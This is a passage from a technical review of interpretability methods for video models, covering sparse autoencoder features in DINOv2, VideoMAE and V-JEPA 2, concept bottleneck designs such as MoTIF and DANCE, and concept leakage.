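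One of the study's controls weakens the case for using classification accuracy as evidence that the features are meaningful concepts. Dokme and Vishwanath trained an autoencoder with random, fixed decoder directions. It reconstructed the activations poorly, yet a classifier on its features reached 19.6 percent accuracy, compared with 19.7 percent for the learned dictionary. Much of the gain may therefore come from spreading 768 numbers over 6,144, which gives a linear classifier more features to use. On Kinetics-400, the standard features scored 28.3 percent and the contrastive ones 30.5 percent, both below the 33.3 percent for raw DINOv2 activations. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to camera movement, because their training pairs the same position in successive frames even if the object there has moved.

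Retrieval results followed a similar pattern. The task was to find clips that match an SSv2 action phrase. With DINOv2, the first result was correct 4.6 percent of the time using raw activations, 13.0 percent using standard features and 13.1 percent using contrastive features, so training for coherence added almost nothing. With VideoMAE, the share rose from 13.4 percent using raw activations to 25.6 percent using standard features and 25.1 percent using the best contrastive features. When Dokme and Vishwanath used the reconstructed activations, which have the original 768 numbers, the gains shrank to 0.8 points for DINOv2 and 1.8 for VideoMAE.

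The ablation set the features with the largest weights in the action classifier to zero. Removing ten of the contrastive features cut accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random ones had no effect. For the standard autoencoder, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one point. Contrastive training thus concentrates the classifier's evidence in a few features that a person could inspect. The ablation tested only the added classifier and removed nothing from DINOv2 or VideoMAE, so it does not show that these models themselves use the features.

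A concept can look temporal without being temporal, as the DINOv2 results show. One feature was most active in clips of "pushing something off the table", mainly on the pushing hand. It cannot depend on a second frame, because DINOv2 processes each frame alone and the trained autoencoder encodes each token alone. It must therefore respond to how a hand looks when it pushes, though a viewer would naturally call it a pushing feature. The steadiest features in the table also come from DINOv2, so coherence over time is no sign of temporal content either. If anything, the contrastive term works against some temporal features. A feature that marked the instant the door starts to move would have to change between neighbouring frames, and the training penalises such changes.

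Video encoders can have temporal features, but these may be rare. Using a statistical test designed to exclude static features, Li and colleagues flagged between 0.21 and 2.80 percent of the sparse features in their video models as temporal, and none in the image model DINOv2. They used the older penalty-based autoencoder to avoid flicker.

Dokme and Vishwanath also found a flaw in a common measure of whether a feature stands for a single thing. The measure scores how similar the clips that most activate the feature are to each other. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.35 when similarity was computed from each model's own activations. Both scored 0.68 when similarity was computed with the image-text model CLIP, so VideoMAE's apparent advantage came largely from how similarity was measured.

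### State changes in V-JEPA 2

Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, looked for features tied to changes in an object's state, such as its shape or texture. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos filmed with head-mounted cameras. Half of the clips show such a change, and annotators had marked the frame in which it begins. V-JEPA 2 turns each clip into 32 time steps of 256 tokens. Tjitrahardja trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features on these tokens, and 32 of the features could be active at once.

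The first question was whether the features preserve information about state changes. Linear probes had to decide whether a clip contained one. The measure is the probability that the probe ranks a random clip with a change above a random clip without one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Input to the probe | Original activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the whole clip | 0.623 | – |
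| 8 time steps | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| 32 time steps | 0.702 | 0.751 |

Training and validation clips came from different videos, so the probe could not rely on recognising a kitchen it had seen before. Keeping more time steps helped with both kinds of input. The sparse features did better, but this result is harder to interpret because their probe had 524,288 inputs rather than 32,768, it was trained with different software and settings, and the data was split only once.

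To choose features to inspect, Tjitrahardja computed each feature's mean activation within two time steps of the annotated moment and subtracted its mean activation in the rest of the clip. Tjitrahardja then manually reviewed five clips for each of the ten features with the largest difference, and described five of the features as a hand manipulating nearby material, a hand changing its hold on an object, a hand approaching before contact, a hand applying force, and a hand-held tool moving downwards. The other five remained ambiguous.

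The descriptions are cautious, but the way the clips were chosen favours them. All the reviewed examples peaked close to the annotated moment. In first-person video, objects mostly change state because someone's hands are changing them, so almost any frame from that window would show a hand at work. The ten features with the most negative differences had the reverse problem, because their examples came from outside the window and were all described as showing a person carrying on with a task while nothing changed abruptly. Mixing in clips picked for randomly chosen features, without telling the reviewer which clips these were, would show how much of each description comes from the feature and how much from the window. Classifiers with built-in concepts also differ in how they label their concepts. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) gives them text labels from the start, whereas *Disentangled Concepts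 Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) identifies clusters of body poses only by number.

Tjitrahardja also tested whether features peak later in clips where the state change starts later, as they should if they mark its start. Across 1,000 clips, the strongest rank correlation for any feature was 0.15 in absolute value, and none of the five most strongly correlated features was among the ten reviewed. Tjitrahardja takes the weak correlations as evidence that the reviewed features respond to what is visible around the change, not to a fixed position in the clip.

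The correlations do not rule out that a feature responds to a fixed position in the clip. The annotated moment falls on average at time step 14.8 of 32, near the middle. A feature that always peaked mid-clip, whatever happened there, could be more active around the annotated moment than elsewhere, yet have no correlation with the moment's exact position. Giving each clip another clip's annotation and recomputing the difference in activity would test this. If the difference hardly shrinks, the feature responds to position in the clip, not to the annotated event. Tjitrahardja lists this shuffled comparison among the work still to do, along with larger blinded reviews and experiments that remove features from the model.

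Even a feature that passed might not be temporal. The clearest of the five, feature 3610, was active when a hand changed its grip on an object or repositioned it. Changing grip takes time, but the feature could be responding to something visible in a single frame, such as fingers half closed around a jar. Freezing each clip on the frame where feature 3610 peaks, and checking whether it stays active, would show whether this V-JEPA 2 feature depends on the hand's movement.

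## How do models that are interpretable by design explain an action over time?

With V-JEPA 2, a person had to watch clips and guess what each feature stood for. In ante-hoc models, the designers choose the concepts first, and the network must describe a clip in those concepts before it predicts a label. The concepts may be words, sequences of body poses or tracked regions. Nobody has to name them afterwards, but their scores may not measure what the names suggest.

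### From concept scores to a label

Most of these models are concept bottlenecks. For a clip $V$, they compute

$$x=f(V),\qquad z=W_Cx,\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(W_Az+b).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the clip into a vector $x$, and the matrix $W_C$ turns $x$ into a vector $z$ with one score per concept. The final classifier, the matrix $W_A$, computes the class scores from $z$ alone. A concept contributes its score times its weight for a class, so if "hand on handle" scores 0.8 and has a weight of 2 for "opening a door", it contributes 1.6 to that class's score.

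This design comes from still images, where one set of scores is enough. The simplest way to extend it to video is to score several short windows of the clip and average the results, which loses their order. Suppose the scores for "shut door" and "open door" are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) in three successive windows. Playing the clip backwards reverses the order of the scores, but the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so a classifier that receives only the average can't tell opening from closing. Adding a concept such as "door swinging open" could distinguish them, but then the encoder has to detect the movement within a window, and the explanation doesn't show how it does so.

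Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022) introduced an early concept bottleneck for video in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*. They collected short written explanations of why a clip deserved its label, such as "foul" in baseball. Their method, CoDEx, extracts phrases like "the batter hit the ball", groups similar ones, and keeps a small set that preserves most of the information about the label. The grouping compares labels as well as wording, because two explanations can have almost identical wording but opposite meanings, as when a pitch goes inside or outside the strike zone. The bottleneck reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percent, and in a user study people preferred its concepts to those from baseline methods. But each phrase has a single entry in the concept vector for the whole video, so the vector can record that a batter hit the ball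 and that a fielder caught it, but not which came first.

Two designs from that period, both for still images, also have built-in explanations. Karim and Wildes describe the ConceptTransformer as a classifier module that can be added to another network. It uses attention between the input features and a set of concept embeddings, and an extra training loss pushes the attention weights towards values that experts consider plausible. B-cos networks, which don't use concepts, replace the linear units of an existing architecture, such as a convolutional network, with units that promote alignment between weights and input. The whole computation for one input then reduces to a single linear map, which can be displayed as a picture for each class. Neither design includes anything specific to frame order.

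### A separate attention for each concept

*Concepts in Motion*, by Knab, Marton and colleagues, introduces MoTIF (Moving Temporal Interpretable Framework), which cuts each video into windows, usually of 16 frames, and keeps them separate until the last step. For a few training videos per class, a vision-language model takes the windows and the class label and lists the objects and actions in them. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 190 to 370 concepts for Breakfast, a dataset of people preparing ten kinds of breakfast, and about 1,700 to 2,300 for SSv2. A frozen image-text encoder then scores every window against every concept by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, producing a table with one row per window and one column per concept.

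Ordinary attention would mix the columns, and after one layer the column for "open door" would also contain information about hands and handles. MoTIF therefore gives each concept $c$ its own attention over time:

$$a^{(c)}_{t,u}=\operatorname{softmax}_u\!\left(\theta_Q^{(c)}x_{t,c}\,\theta_K^{(c)}x_{u,c}\right),\qquad x'_{t,c}=\sum_u a^{(c)}_{t,u}\,\theta_V^{(c)}x_{u,c}.$$

Here $x_{t,c}$ is the score of concept $c$ in window $t$ plus a position code. Three learned numbers per concept, $\theta_Q$, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$, replace the query, key and value matrices of ordinary attention.

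Take the concept "open door" in three windows of a door being opened, with scores of 0, 0 and 1. Let the position codes be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let all three learned numbers be 1. The inputs are then 0, 0.5 and 2:

| Window | Input | Weight on window 1 | Weight on window 2 | Weight on window 3 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
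| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.90 |

For window 2, the products with the three inputs are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the softmax turns them into the weights in the second row. If the clip runs backwards, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the new values are 0.88, 0.86 and 0.88. The two directions now give different values. As in other transformers, this difference comes entirely from the position codes, and the pooling step that follows does not depend on order either.

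Because the concepts are kept separate, the attention can relate "open door" in window 1 to "open door" in window 3, but not "hand on handle" in window 1 to "open door" in window 3. The model can still learn from the position codes that one concept tends to occur early and the other late, but it cannot directly represent that one led to the other.

### Global, local and temporal explanations

After the attention step, MoTIF rescales each value and makes it positive, which gives the final activation $Z_{t,c}$. A linear classifier computes a score $s_t$ for class $k$ in every window, and a soft version of the maximum combines the windows:

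$$s_t=\sum_c W_{k,c}Z_{t,c}+b_k,\qquad \hat s=\tau\log\sum_t e^{s_t/\tau},\qquad \pi_t=\frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest-scoring windows dominate, and $\pi_t$ is the weight of window $t$ in the prediction. Knab and colleagues derive three kinds of explanation from these quantities.

The local explanation lists the contributions $W_{k,c}Z_{t,c}$ within a window. Suppose "open door" contributes 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9 to "opening a door" in the three windows, and "hand on handle" contributes 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. With no bias, the window scores are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0, and with $\tau=1$ the windows get weights of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. The global explanation is the average of the contributions under these weights, which is 1.43 for "open door" and 0.34 for "hand on handle". "Hand on handle" therefore looks minor over the whole clip, although it supplied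 a third of the score in window 2.

The temporal explanation is the attention map of a single concept. In a clip of someone making a sandwich, the map for "bagel" had vertical stripes, meaning that many windows drew on the same few windows where the bagel was prominent. In a kayaking clip, the map for "paddle" was nearly even. Knab and colleagues warn against treating a peak in the map as evidence by itself, because it shows only which windows supplied context. In the door example, window 2 scored 0 for "open door", but after attention its value was 1.22, mostly because of window 3. A local explanation could then attribute an open door to window 2 even though none is visible there. Readers can catch this by checking the original concept scores.

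The three explanations together can help diagnose a mistake. MoTIF predicted "eat" for a film clip labelled "throw", in which a pirate eats an apple and then throws it away. The concept "eat" had the largest contribution, and its attention map concentrated on the early windows, where the apple is clearly visible. In another clip, the model confused applying lipstick with shaving a beard because the person was sitting down and the concept "barber chair" was active. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

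Local explanations add more for some videos than for others. The four most important concepts in a window overlapped with the four for the whole video by 67 percent on average on Breakfast, and by 92 percent on UCF101, which has much shorter clips. Knab and colleagues also asked eight people to compare two versions of the explanations for 24 videos, with three ratings per video. Raters preferred a list of four global concepts and four from a particular window 55.6 percent of the time, and a list of eight global concepts 23.6 percent of the time. The rest were ties. These ratings measure how useful the explanations seemed, not whether they helped anyone predict the model's behaviour.

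### What the separation costs

The fairest baseline for MoTIF is a bottleneck with the same encoder and concepts that averages over the windows. With the largest version of the Perception Encoder, an image-text model adapted to video, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with averaged windows | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
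| MoTIF | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
| MoTIF-ST | 87.3 | 82.1 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| TSM, no concepts | 59.1 | 73.5 | 95.9 | 61.7 |
| VideoMAE V2, no concepts | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

MoTIF beats the averaging bottleneck on all four datasets, but on SSv2 it is 36 points behind VideoMAE V2. Part of that gap comes from the frozen encoder, since adapting a smaller version of the Perception Encoder to SSv2 raised MoTIF's score from 37.3 to 44.8 percent. The other comparisons with black-box models are less informative about the bottleneck, because the encoders differ in size and training.

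Another part comes from keeping the concepts separate. When Knab and colleagues replaced MoTIF's attention with ordinary attention, which mixes concepts, accuracy on SSv2 rose by up to 10.1 points, but the explanations got worse. For a clip of someone shooting a bow, MoTIF's leading concepts were "bow", "mount" and "shoot". With ordinary attention, they were "frown" and "face", and every other concept was close to zero. A language model compared 400 pairs of explanations without being told their source. It rated MoTIF's better in 67.3 percent of cases and those from ordinary attention better in 17.3 percent.

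As a compromise, MoTIF-ST lets the concepts within a window attend to one another before the separate temporal attention, but scales the result down to a tenth before adding it. To measure the mixing, Knab and colleagues added 0.1 to one concept's input and divided the average change in the other concepts' outputs by the change in that concept's own output. They repeated this for 16 concepts in each of 100 SSv2 videos. The ratio was 0.14 percent in standard MoTIF and 6.82 percent in MoTIF-ST. Some mixing occurs even in standard MoTIF because one normalisation step uses the mean and variance of all the concepts in a window.

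These figures are averages per concept, and the SSv2 vocabulary has about 2,000 concepts. If altering one concept changes each of the others by 0.14 percent as much, those changes add up to about 2.8 times the change in the altered concept. MoTIF keeps any two concepts almost independent, but altering one can still shift a class score through many tiny changes in the others. In MoTIF-ST, these changes would add up to about 136 times the change in the altered concept.

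### How much of MoTIF's accuracy depends on order

To find out whether MoTIF can use order at all, Knab and colleagues made 1,989 artificial sequences in five classes, such as rising, falling and U-shaped. They then shuffled the sequences, and did the same with the windows of real videos. The next table gives the results in percent for the smaller Perception Encoder and a simpler set of concepts:

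| Dataset | Averaged windows | MoTIF | MoTIF, shuffled windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 35.5 | 87.0 | 21.1 |
| Breakfast | 81.0 | 87.3 | 85.2–86.6 |
| HMDB51 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 77.1–78.5 |
| UCF101 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.5–94.6 |
| SSv2 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 26.9–27.4 |

On the artificial sequences, shuffling reduces MoTIF to chance (20 percent). The averaging model scores 35.5 percent with or without shuffling, so the averages must contain some information about the class, although the task was supposed to depend on order alone. Still, the difference between 35.5 and 87.0 percent shows that MoTIF can learn order when the task depends on it.

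On real videos, MoTIF mostly doesn't need to use temporal order. It scores 6.3 points higher than the averaging model on Breakfast, and shuffling the windows lowers its score by at most 2.1 points, so most of the gain must come from something other than order, probably the pooling. If a decisive concept appears in only one window out of ten, averaging reduces its strength to a tenth, while the soft maximum preserves much of it. Order matters more on SSv2, where shuffling removes 2.6 to 3.1 points of MoTIF's 4.5-point advantage. These tests keep the frames inside each window in order, so they measure only what MoTIF's own attention contributes.

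### Letting the concepts mix

To recognise the recipe in a five-minute cooking video with a dozen steps, a model may need to relate different concepts across those steps. Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, therefore keep the table of concept scores but feed it to an ordinary transformer. They score six-second windows, starting every three seconds, against thousands of concepts. A learned matrix compresses each window's scores to 512 numbers, and the transformer then relates the windows to one another.

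They wanted to know how detailed the concepts should be. The most detailed set uses the dataset's own descriptions of the steps, such as "add some parmesan cheese and salt to pot". The middle set splits these into verb phrases, such as "add salt to pot". The coarsest set has separate objects and actions, such as "parmesan cheese" and "add salt". They tested all three on YouCook2, with 89 recipes, and on 44 classes of household activity from ActivityNet. The accuracies in percent were:

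| Scores kept per window | YouCook2: full steps | YouCook2: verb phrases | YouCook2: objects and actions | ActivityNet: full steps | ActivityNet: verb phrases | ActivityNet: objects and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.4 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Top 10 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Top 20 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Top 40 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 93.4 |

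For the coarsest set, "top 20" means the 20 highest-scoring objects and the 20 highest-scoring actions. The same kind of transformer without concepts, trained directly on the encoder's video features, reached 90.7 percent on YouCook2 and 94.3 percent on ActivityNet. The best concept models reached 89.5 and 93.5 percent, so using concepts lowered the score by about one point. This comparison isolates the effect of the concepts better than MoTIF's comparison with black-box models does, because both sides use the same encoder.

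Keeping only the top concepts mattered far more than the level of detail, and it raised accuracy on YouCook2 by 14 to 17 points. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest that thousands of weak, irrelevant scores act as noise. Dropping them also shortens the explanation, from about 9,000 scores per window to 20 or 40.

Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest that the level of detail makes little difference because the text encoder responds mainly to the central verb and object. The classes probably help too, since recipes often differ in their ingredients. In SSv2, a label can depend on whether something moves left to right or right to left, so the words this encoder may neglect could be the ones that distinguish the labels. Yoshiyama and colleagues plan to test short clips of single actions.

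Their ablation provides weaker evidence about order than MoTIF's shuffling test. Averaging the concept scores over time and classifying them with a small feed-forward network gave 86.0 percent accuracy on YouCook2, compared with 89.5 percent for the transformer. But the transformer can also combine concepts within a window and give some windows more weight, neither of which depends on the order of the windows. Shuffling the windows while keeping the transformer would isolate the effect of order. Even if order accounted for all 3.5 points, the averages alone would identify the recipe in most videos.

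Because the transformer mixes concepts, multiplying a concept's score by its weight no longer gives its contribution. Yoshiyama and colleagues instead estimate a concept's importance after training, as in a post-hoc method. They set its scores to zero in every window and measure how much the probability of the correct class falls. For a video of spaghetti and meatballs, setting the most important concept's scores to zero lowered the probability by about 0.06. For miso soup, the largest drop was only about 0.007. They think this is because the soup has several equally important steps. The concepts may also be redundant, like near-identical frames, so that removing one changes little. The top two for the soup were "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup" and "dissolve some miso in the boiling broth", and masking both together would show whether redundancy explains the small drop.

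The scores did help explain why the model mistook a video of bulgogi for galbi, another Korean beef dish. The five most influential concepts, including "cut the short ribs into pieces", all counted against the correct answer.

### Pose sequences as concepts

The concepts described so far are all words, but some movements are hard to put into words. Most people recognise a golf swing at once but would struggle to describe how the torso turns. Jongseo Lee and colleagues therefore argue in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (NeurIPS 2025) that a model should explain motion by showing it. Their model, DANCE, represents motion concepts as pose sequences, and object and scene concepts as words.

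To find the motion concepts, the method selects several short key clips from each training video, around frames where the pixels change a lot. A pose estimator locates the person's joints in every frame, and a clustering algorithm groups similar sequences of joint positions. Each cluster is one concept, illustrated by the sequence nearest its centre. For example, one cluster might be shown as a stick figure lowering its arms, and another as a figure lifting them. Every training video then gets a label for each cluster, which is 1 if any of its key clips belongs to that cluster and 0 otherwise.

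The language model GPT-4o supplies the object and scene concepts, such as "baseball bat" and "tennis court", when asked which objects and scenes usually appear in each action. An image-text model for video estimates how well each of these concepts fits each training video. Lee and colleagues then train linear layers to predict all three kinds of concept from the features of a frozen VideoMAE, and a sparse linear classifier to predict the action from the concept scores.

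The stick figure in a DANCE explanation therefore comes from a training video, not from a pose estimator run on the new video. The score next to it is a prediction from VideoMAE's features, which also contain information about objects and background. The pose sequence preserves order within a key clip, but the labels don't record the order of the key clips. For a bench press, the two main motion concepts were "lowering" and "lifting", and the labels would be the same whichever came first.

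In the main comparison, every model used the same VideoMAE encoder. The row for motion in words gives the results of two bottlenecks in which GPT-4o wrote the motion concepts:

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE without concepts | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| Motion in words | 87.4–89.9% | 96.3–97.7% | 65.3–66.5% | 83.7–85.5% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |

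DANCE matches or slightly beats the black-box model on KTH and Penn Action, which contain simple actions and sports exercises. It scores 2.8 points lower than the black-box model on HAA-100, a reduced version of HAA500, which is a dataset of 500 fine-grained human actions. But it still beats the models that describe motion in words by at least 4 points there. One of those models had the same object and scene concepts as DANCE, so DANCE's advantage over it must come from the motion concepts or how they were labelled.

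MoTIF's results on these datasets don't show which approach is better. MoTIF scored 61.3 percent on HAA-100 with a small image encoder, well below DANCE, and 89.9 percent with the largest Perception Encoder. On the complete HAA500, it scored 84.1 percent. The choice of encoder therefore affects accuracy much more than the choice between the two designs.

Lee and colleagues conducted two user studies. In the first, participants watched a video, read two explanations of the model's prediction, and rated on a five-point scale which one helped them understand the prediction better. The study compared DANCE with GPT-4o's descriptions, with the attributes that come with UCF101, and with VTCD, the concept discovery method of Kowal and colleagues. In each comparison, more than 70 percent of the answers favoured DANCE.

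The second study tested only the motion concepts. For each kind of vocabulary, Lee and colleagues picked a concept at random and showed participants the six clips that activated it most. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept matched the movement. Pose sequences averaged 4.3, UCF101's attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's descriptions 2.3. The result supports the argument that motion is easier to recognise than to describe, but it depends on which concepts were picked. Both studies measure whether the explanations make sense to people, but a clear picture of a movement can be convincing even if the model predicted the action from the background.

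Another experiment gives some evidence that the pose scores don't depend only on the background. Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds. In clips of volleyball spiking, a relevant motion concept was still active, but it contributed nothing to that class's score because its weight was zero. Setting the weight to 1 by hand corrected 98 wrong predictions and introduced only one new error.

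The evidence that DANCE uses order is a single example. It recognised a clip of a full-body bow, but when Lee and colleagues played the clip backwards, it predicted "burpee", supported by a pose sequence of someone standing up. A model sensitive to direction should do this, but showing how often it happens would require the same test on a whole dataset. An earlier model by the same group, *PCBEAR* (2025), also builds its bottleneck from pose clusters, some of single poses and some of sequences. Comparing the two kinds on the same action would show whether the sequence matters or one characteristic posture is enough.

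### Examples and paths of movement

A prototype model compares parts of a new clip with stored parts of training clips and bases its prediction on the similarities, so its explanation has the form "this looks like that". *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (2020) used this approach to detect fake faces in video. Its prototypes can capture artefacts that develop over several frames, such as flickering, and a separate module uses rules of temporal logic to check how they unfold over time.

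*Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (2023) arranges prototypes in three levels. A clip of someone drying their hair can match prototypes for "human-object interaction", "self-grooming" and "blow dry". If the exact action is wrong, the broader levels may still be right and show at which level the model went wrong. Prototypes lower accuracy. Among the baselines, 3D-ResNet, a convolutional network without prototypes, reached 83.3 percent, while ProtoPNet, a prototype model first designed for images, reached 78.3 percent. The hierarchical model recovered much of this loss.

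A prototype explains an action without words, but the reader has to work out which similarity the model found. If a stored clip of a door opening matches a new one, the reason could be the swing, the handle or the colour of the door, and the reader cannot tell which by comparing the two clips.

*TraCE* (2026) groups paths of movement, or trajectories, computed from optical flow. It uses these groups as concepts alongside object and scene concepts, much as DANCE uses poses. Unlike poses, trajectories can describe the movement of objects such as a door as well as people, and interactions between several moving things. The groups have no names. For questions about a video, the model learns from the correct answers which trajectory groups each candidate answer requires, then checks which of those groups are present in the video.

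### Words, poses and regions compared

For a clip of someone opening a door, the vocabularies offer different evidence:

| Vocabulary | Possible concept | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "pull open door" | The form of the movement |
| Pose sequences | An arm drawing back towards the body | The door |
| Image regions | An outlined door, matched by its appearance | Often the direction of movement |
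| Trajectories | A path along the door's edge | What is moving, unless an object concept adds it |

Words are the easiest to read, and adding action words to object words seems to improve accuracy. With the smaller Perception Encoder, MoTIF reached 33.8 percent on SSv2 using only objects, 36.4 percent using only actions and 37.3 percent using both. But a score for an action word doesn't necessarily reflect movement. With CLIP, which processes still images, MoTIF represents each window by one randomly chosen frame, so a score for "shoot" or "throw" can only reflect how a person looks in that frame. Even so, this version reached 77.1 percent on HMDB51 with action words, compared with 73.4 percent with object words. On SSv2, where appearance is less informative, action words gained only 0.5 points over object words with CLIP, compared with 2.6 points with the Perception Encoder, which combines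 eight frames per window.

Pose sequences show the movement itself, which fits their high ratings in the user study, but they work only for bodies. In first-person videos the camera wearer's body is mostly out of the picture, and in many SSv2 clips the important movement is that of a pen, a cup or a piece of paper. A person may also make nearly the same arm movement when pulling a door open from one side and pulling it shut from the other. DANCE's object concepts could show that a door is present, but they don't track how its state changes.

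A region can represent any object without naming it. Knab and colleagues replaced MoTIF's words with regions and short visual snippets from the segmentation model SAM3. With the same encoder as in the SSv2 test above, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 74.5 percent on HMDB51 and from 37.3 to 32.5 percent on SSv2, but only from 97.0 to 96.7 percent on UCF101. The loss was largest on the datasets where action words had helped, so regions may capture objects better than what happens to them. Trajectories could capture what happens to objects, but optical flow also registers camera movement. If the camera pans left, a motionless door can follow the same path across the picture as a sliding one.

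## Is a built-in explanation more trustworthy than one made afterwards?

Every bottleneck in the last section is a new model, trained instead of explaining an existing video transformer. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be a readable replacement for it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell when.

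An explanation made afterwards can agree with a model's outputs without computing them in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no racial information beyond what age and criminal history carry. She also objects that heat maps leave too much out. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

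Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the rule and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. Much of her evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful columns. For example, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

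The argument fits some post-hoc methods better than others. LIME's linear model only approximates the network, so it will be wrong in places, although one can measure how often by testing it on altered clips that it wasn't fitted to. A removal test measures the network's response directly. If blurring frame 9 lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, that is a fact about the model, though an incomplete one, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model recognised a movement.

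Rudin's rule also applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. On SSv2, MoTIF's accuracy is still more than 30 points below VideoMAE V2's. And a bottleneck model like MoTIF explains only its own predictions, so training one shows nothing about how VideoMAE V2 gets its better results.

### What editing a score can prove

In a bottleneck model, the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which named the design, puts it. No post-hoc method can offer this. If the final classifier is linear with weights $W$, changing concept $c$ by $\delta$ changes the score of class $k$ by exactly $W_{k,c}\,\delta$.

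*Concepts in Motion* reports such edits on video. Knab and colleagues set parts of MoTIF's table of concept scores to zero and counted how many predictions changed:

| What they set to zero | Breakfast | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| The four most influential concepts, in all windows | 97% | 86% |
| Four random concepts, in all windows | 9% | 7% |
| All concepts in the four most influential windows | 27% | 33% |
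| All concepts in four random windows | 4% | 11% |

Removing a few concepts harmed the predictions far more than removing a few moments, probably because the same concept supports the label in many windows. Knab and colleagues also tried to correct 30 wrong predictions where the correct class was among the top five. Changing up to four concepts by hand throughout the clip corrected 80 percent of them on Breakfast and 83 percent on HMDB51. Changing four concepts in single windows corrected only 20 percent on Breakfast and 30 percent on HMDB51.

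The table would look the same if someone swapped the names "bow" and "kayak" in the vocabulary. Edits test how the scores affect the prediction, so they can't show that the score named "bow" measures bows. The repairs are slightly better evidence that the names are accurate, because a person selected the concepts. But someone who knows the correct class and the weights can find edits that favour that class, whatever the names mean.

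### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a decimal number, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Researchers call this extra information concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network only to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and another to tell odd digits from even ones using just those two scores. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were always "no" and useless for the task. The second network was still right 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The first network's scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary of a concept, so a 9 and a 0 can get different low scores although neither is a 4.

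In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) narrowed the bottleneck to a single concept in a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. A classifier given the true value of one concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A bottleneck model trained to predict the concept and the grade together had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten concepts. The single number in the bottleneck evidently contained most of the information the model needed for the grade.

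*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow. By that standard, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on PartImageNet, a set of images with labelled object parts. The dataset has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reaches only about 12 percent accuracy. Bottlenecks that pass on yes-or-no concepts reached 9 to 10 percent. Those that pass on continuous scores or vectors reached 71 to 75 percent, and their concept predictions were 98 to 99 percent correct. About 60 points of their accuracy must come from something other than the presence or absence of the named parts.

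Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept separately:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I(\hat c_i;y)$ is the information that the predicted score of concept $i$ gives about the label $y$, $I(c_i;y)$ is the information that its true value gives, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. Alshami and colleagues use the average over concepts and suggest that accurate concepts limit leakage, but their accuracies on PartImageNet are evidence against this. An average over single concepts can also miss information that is available only from 40 scores taken together.

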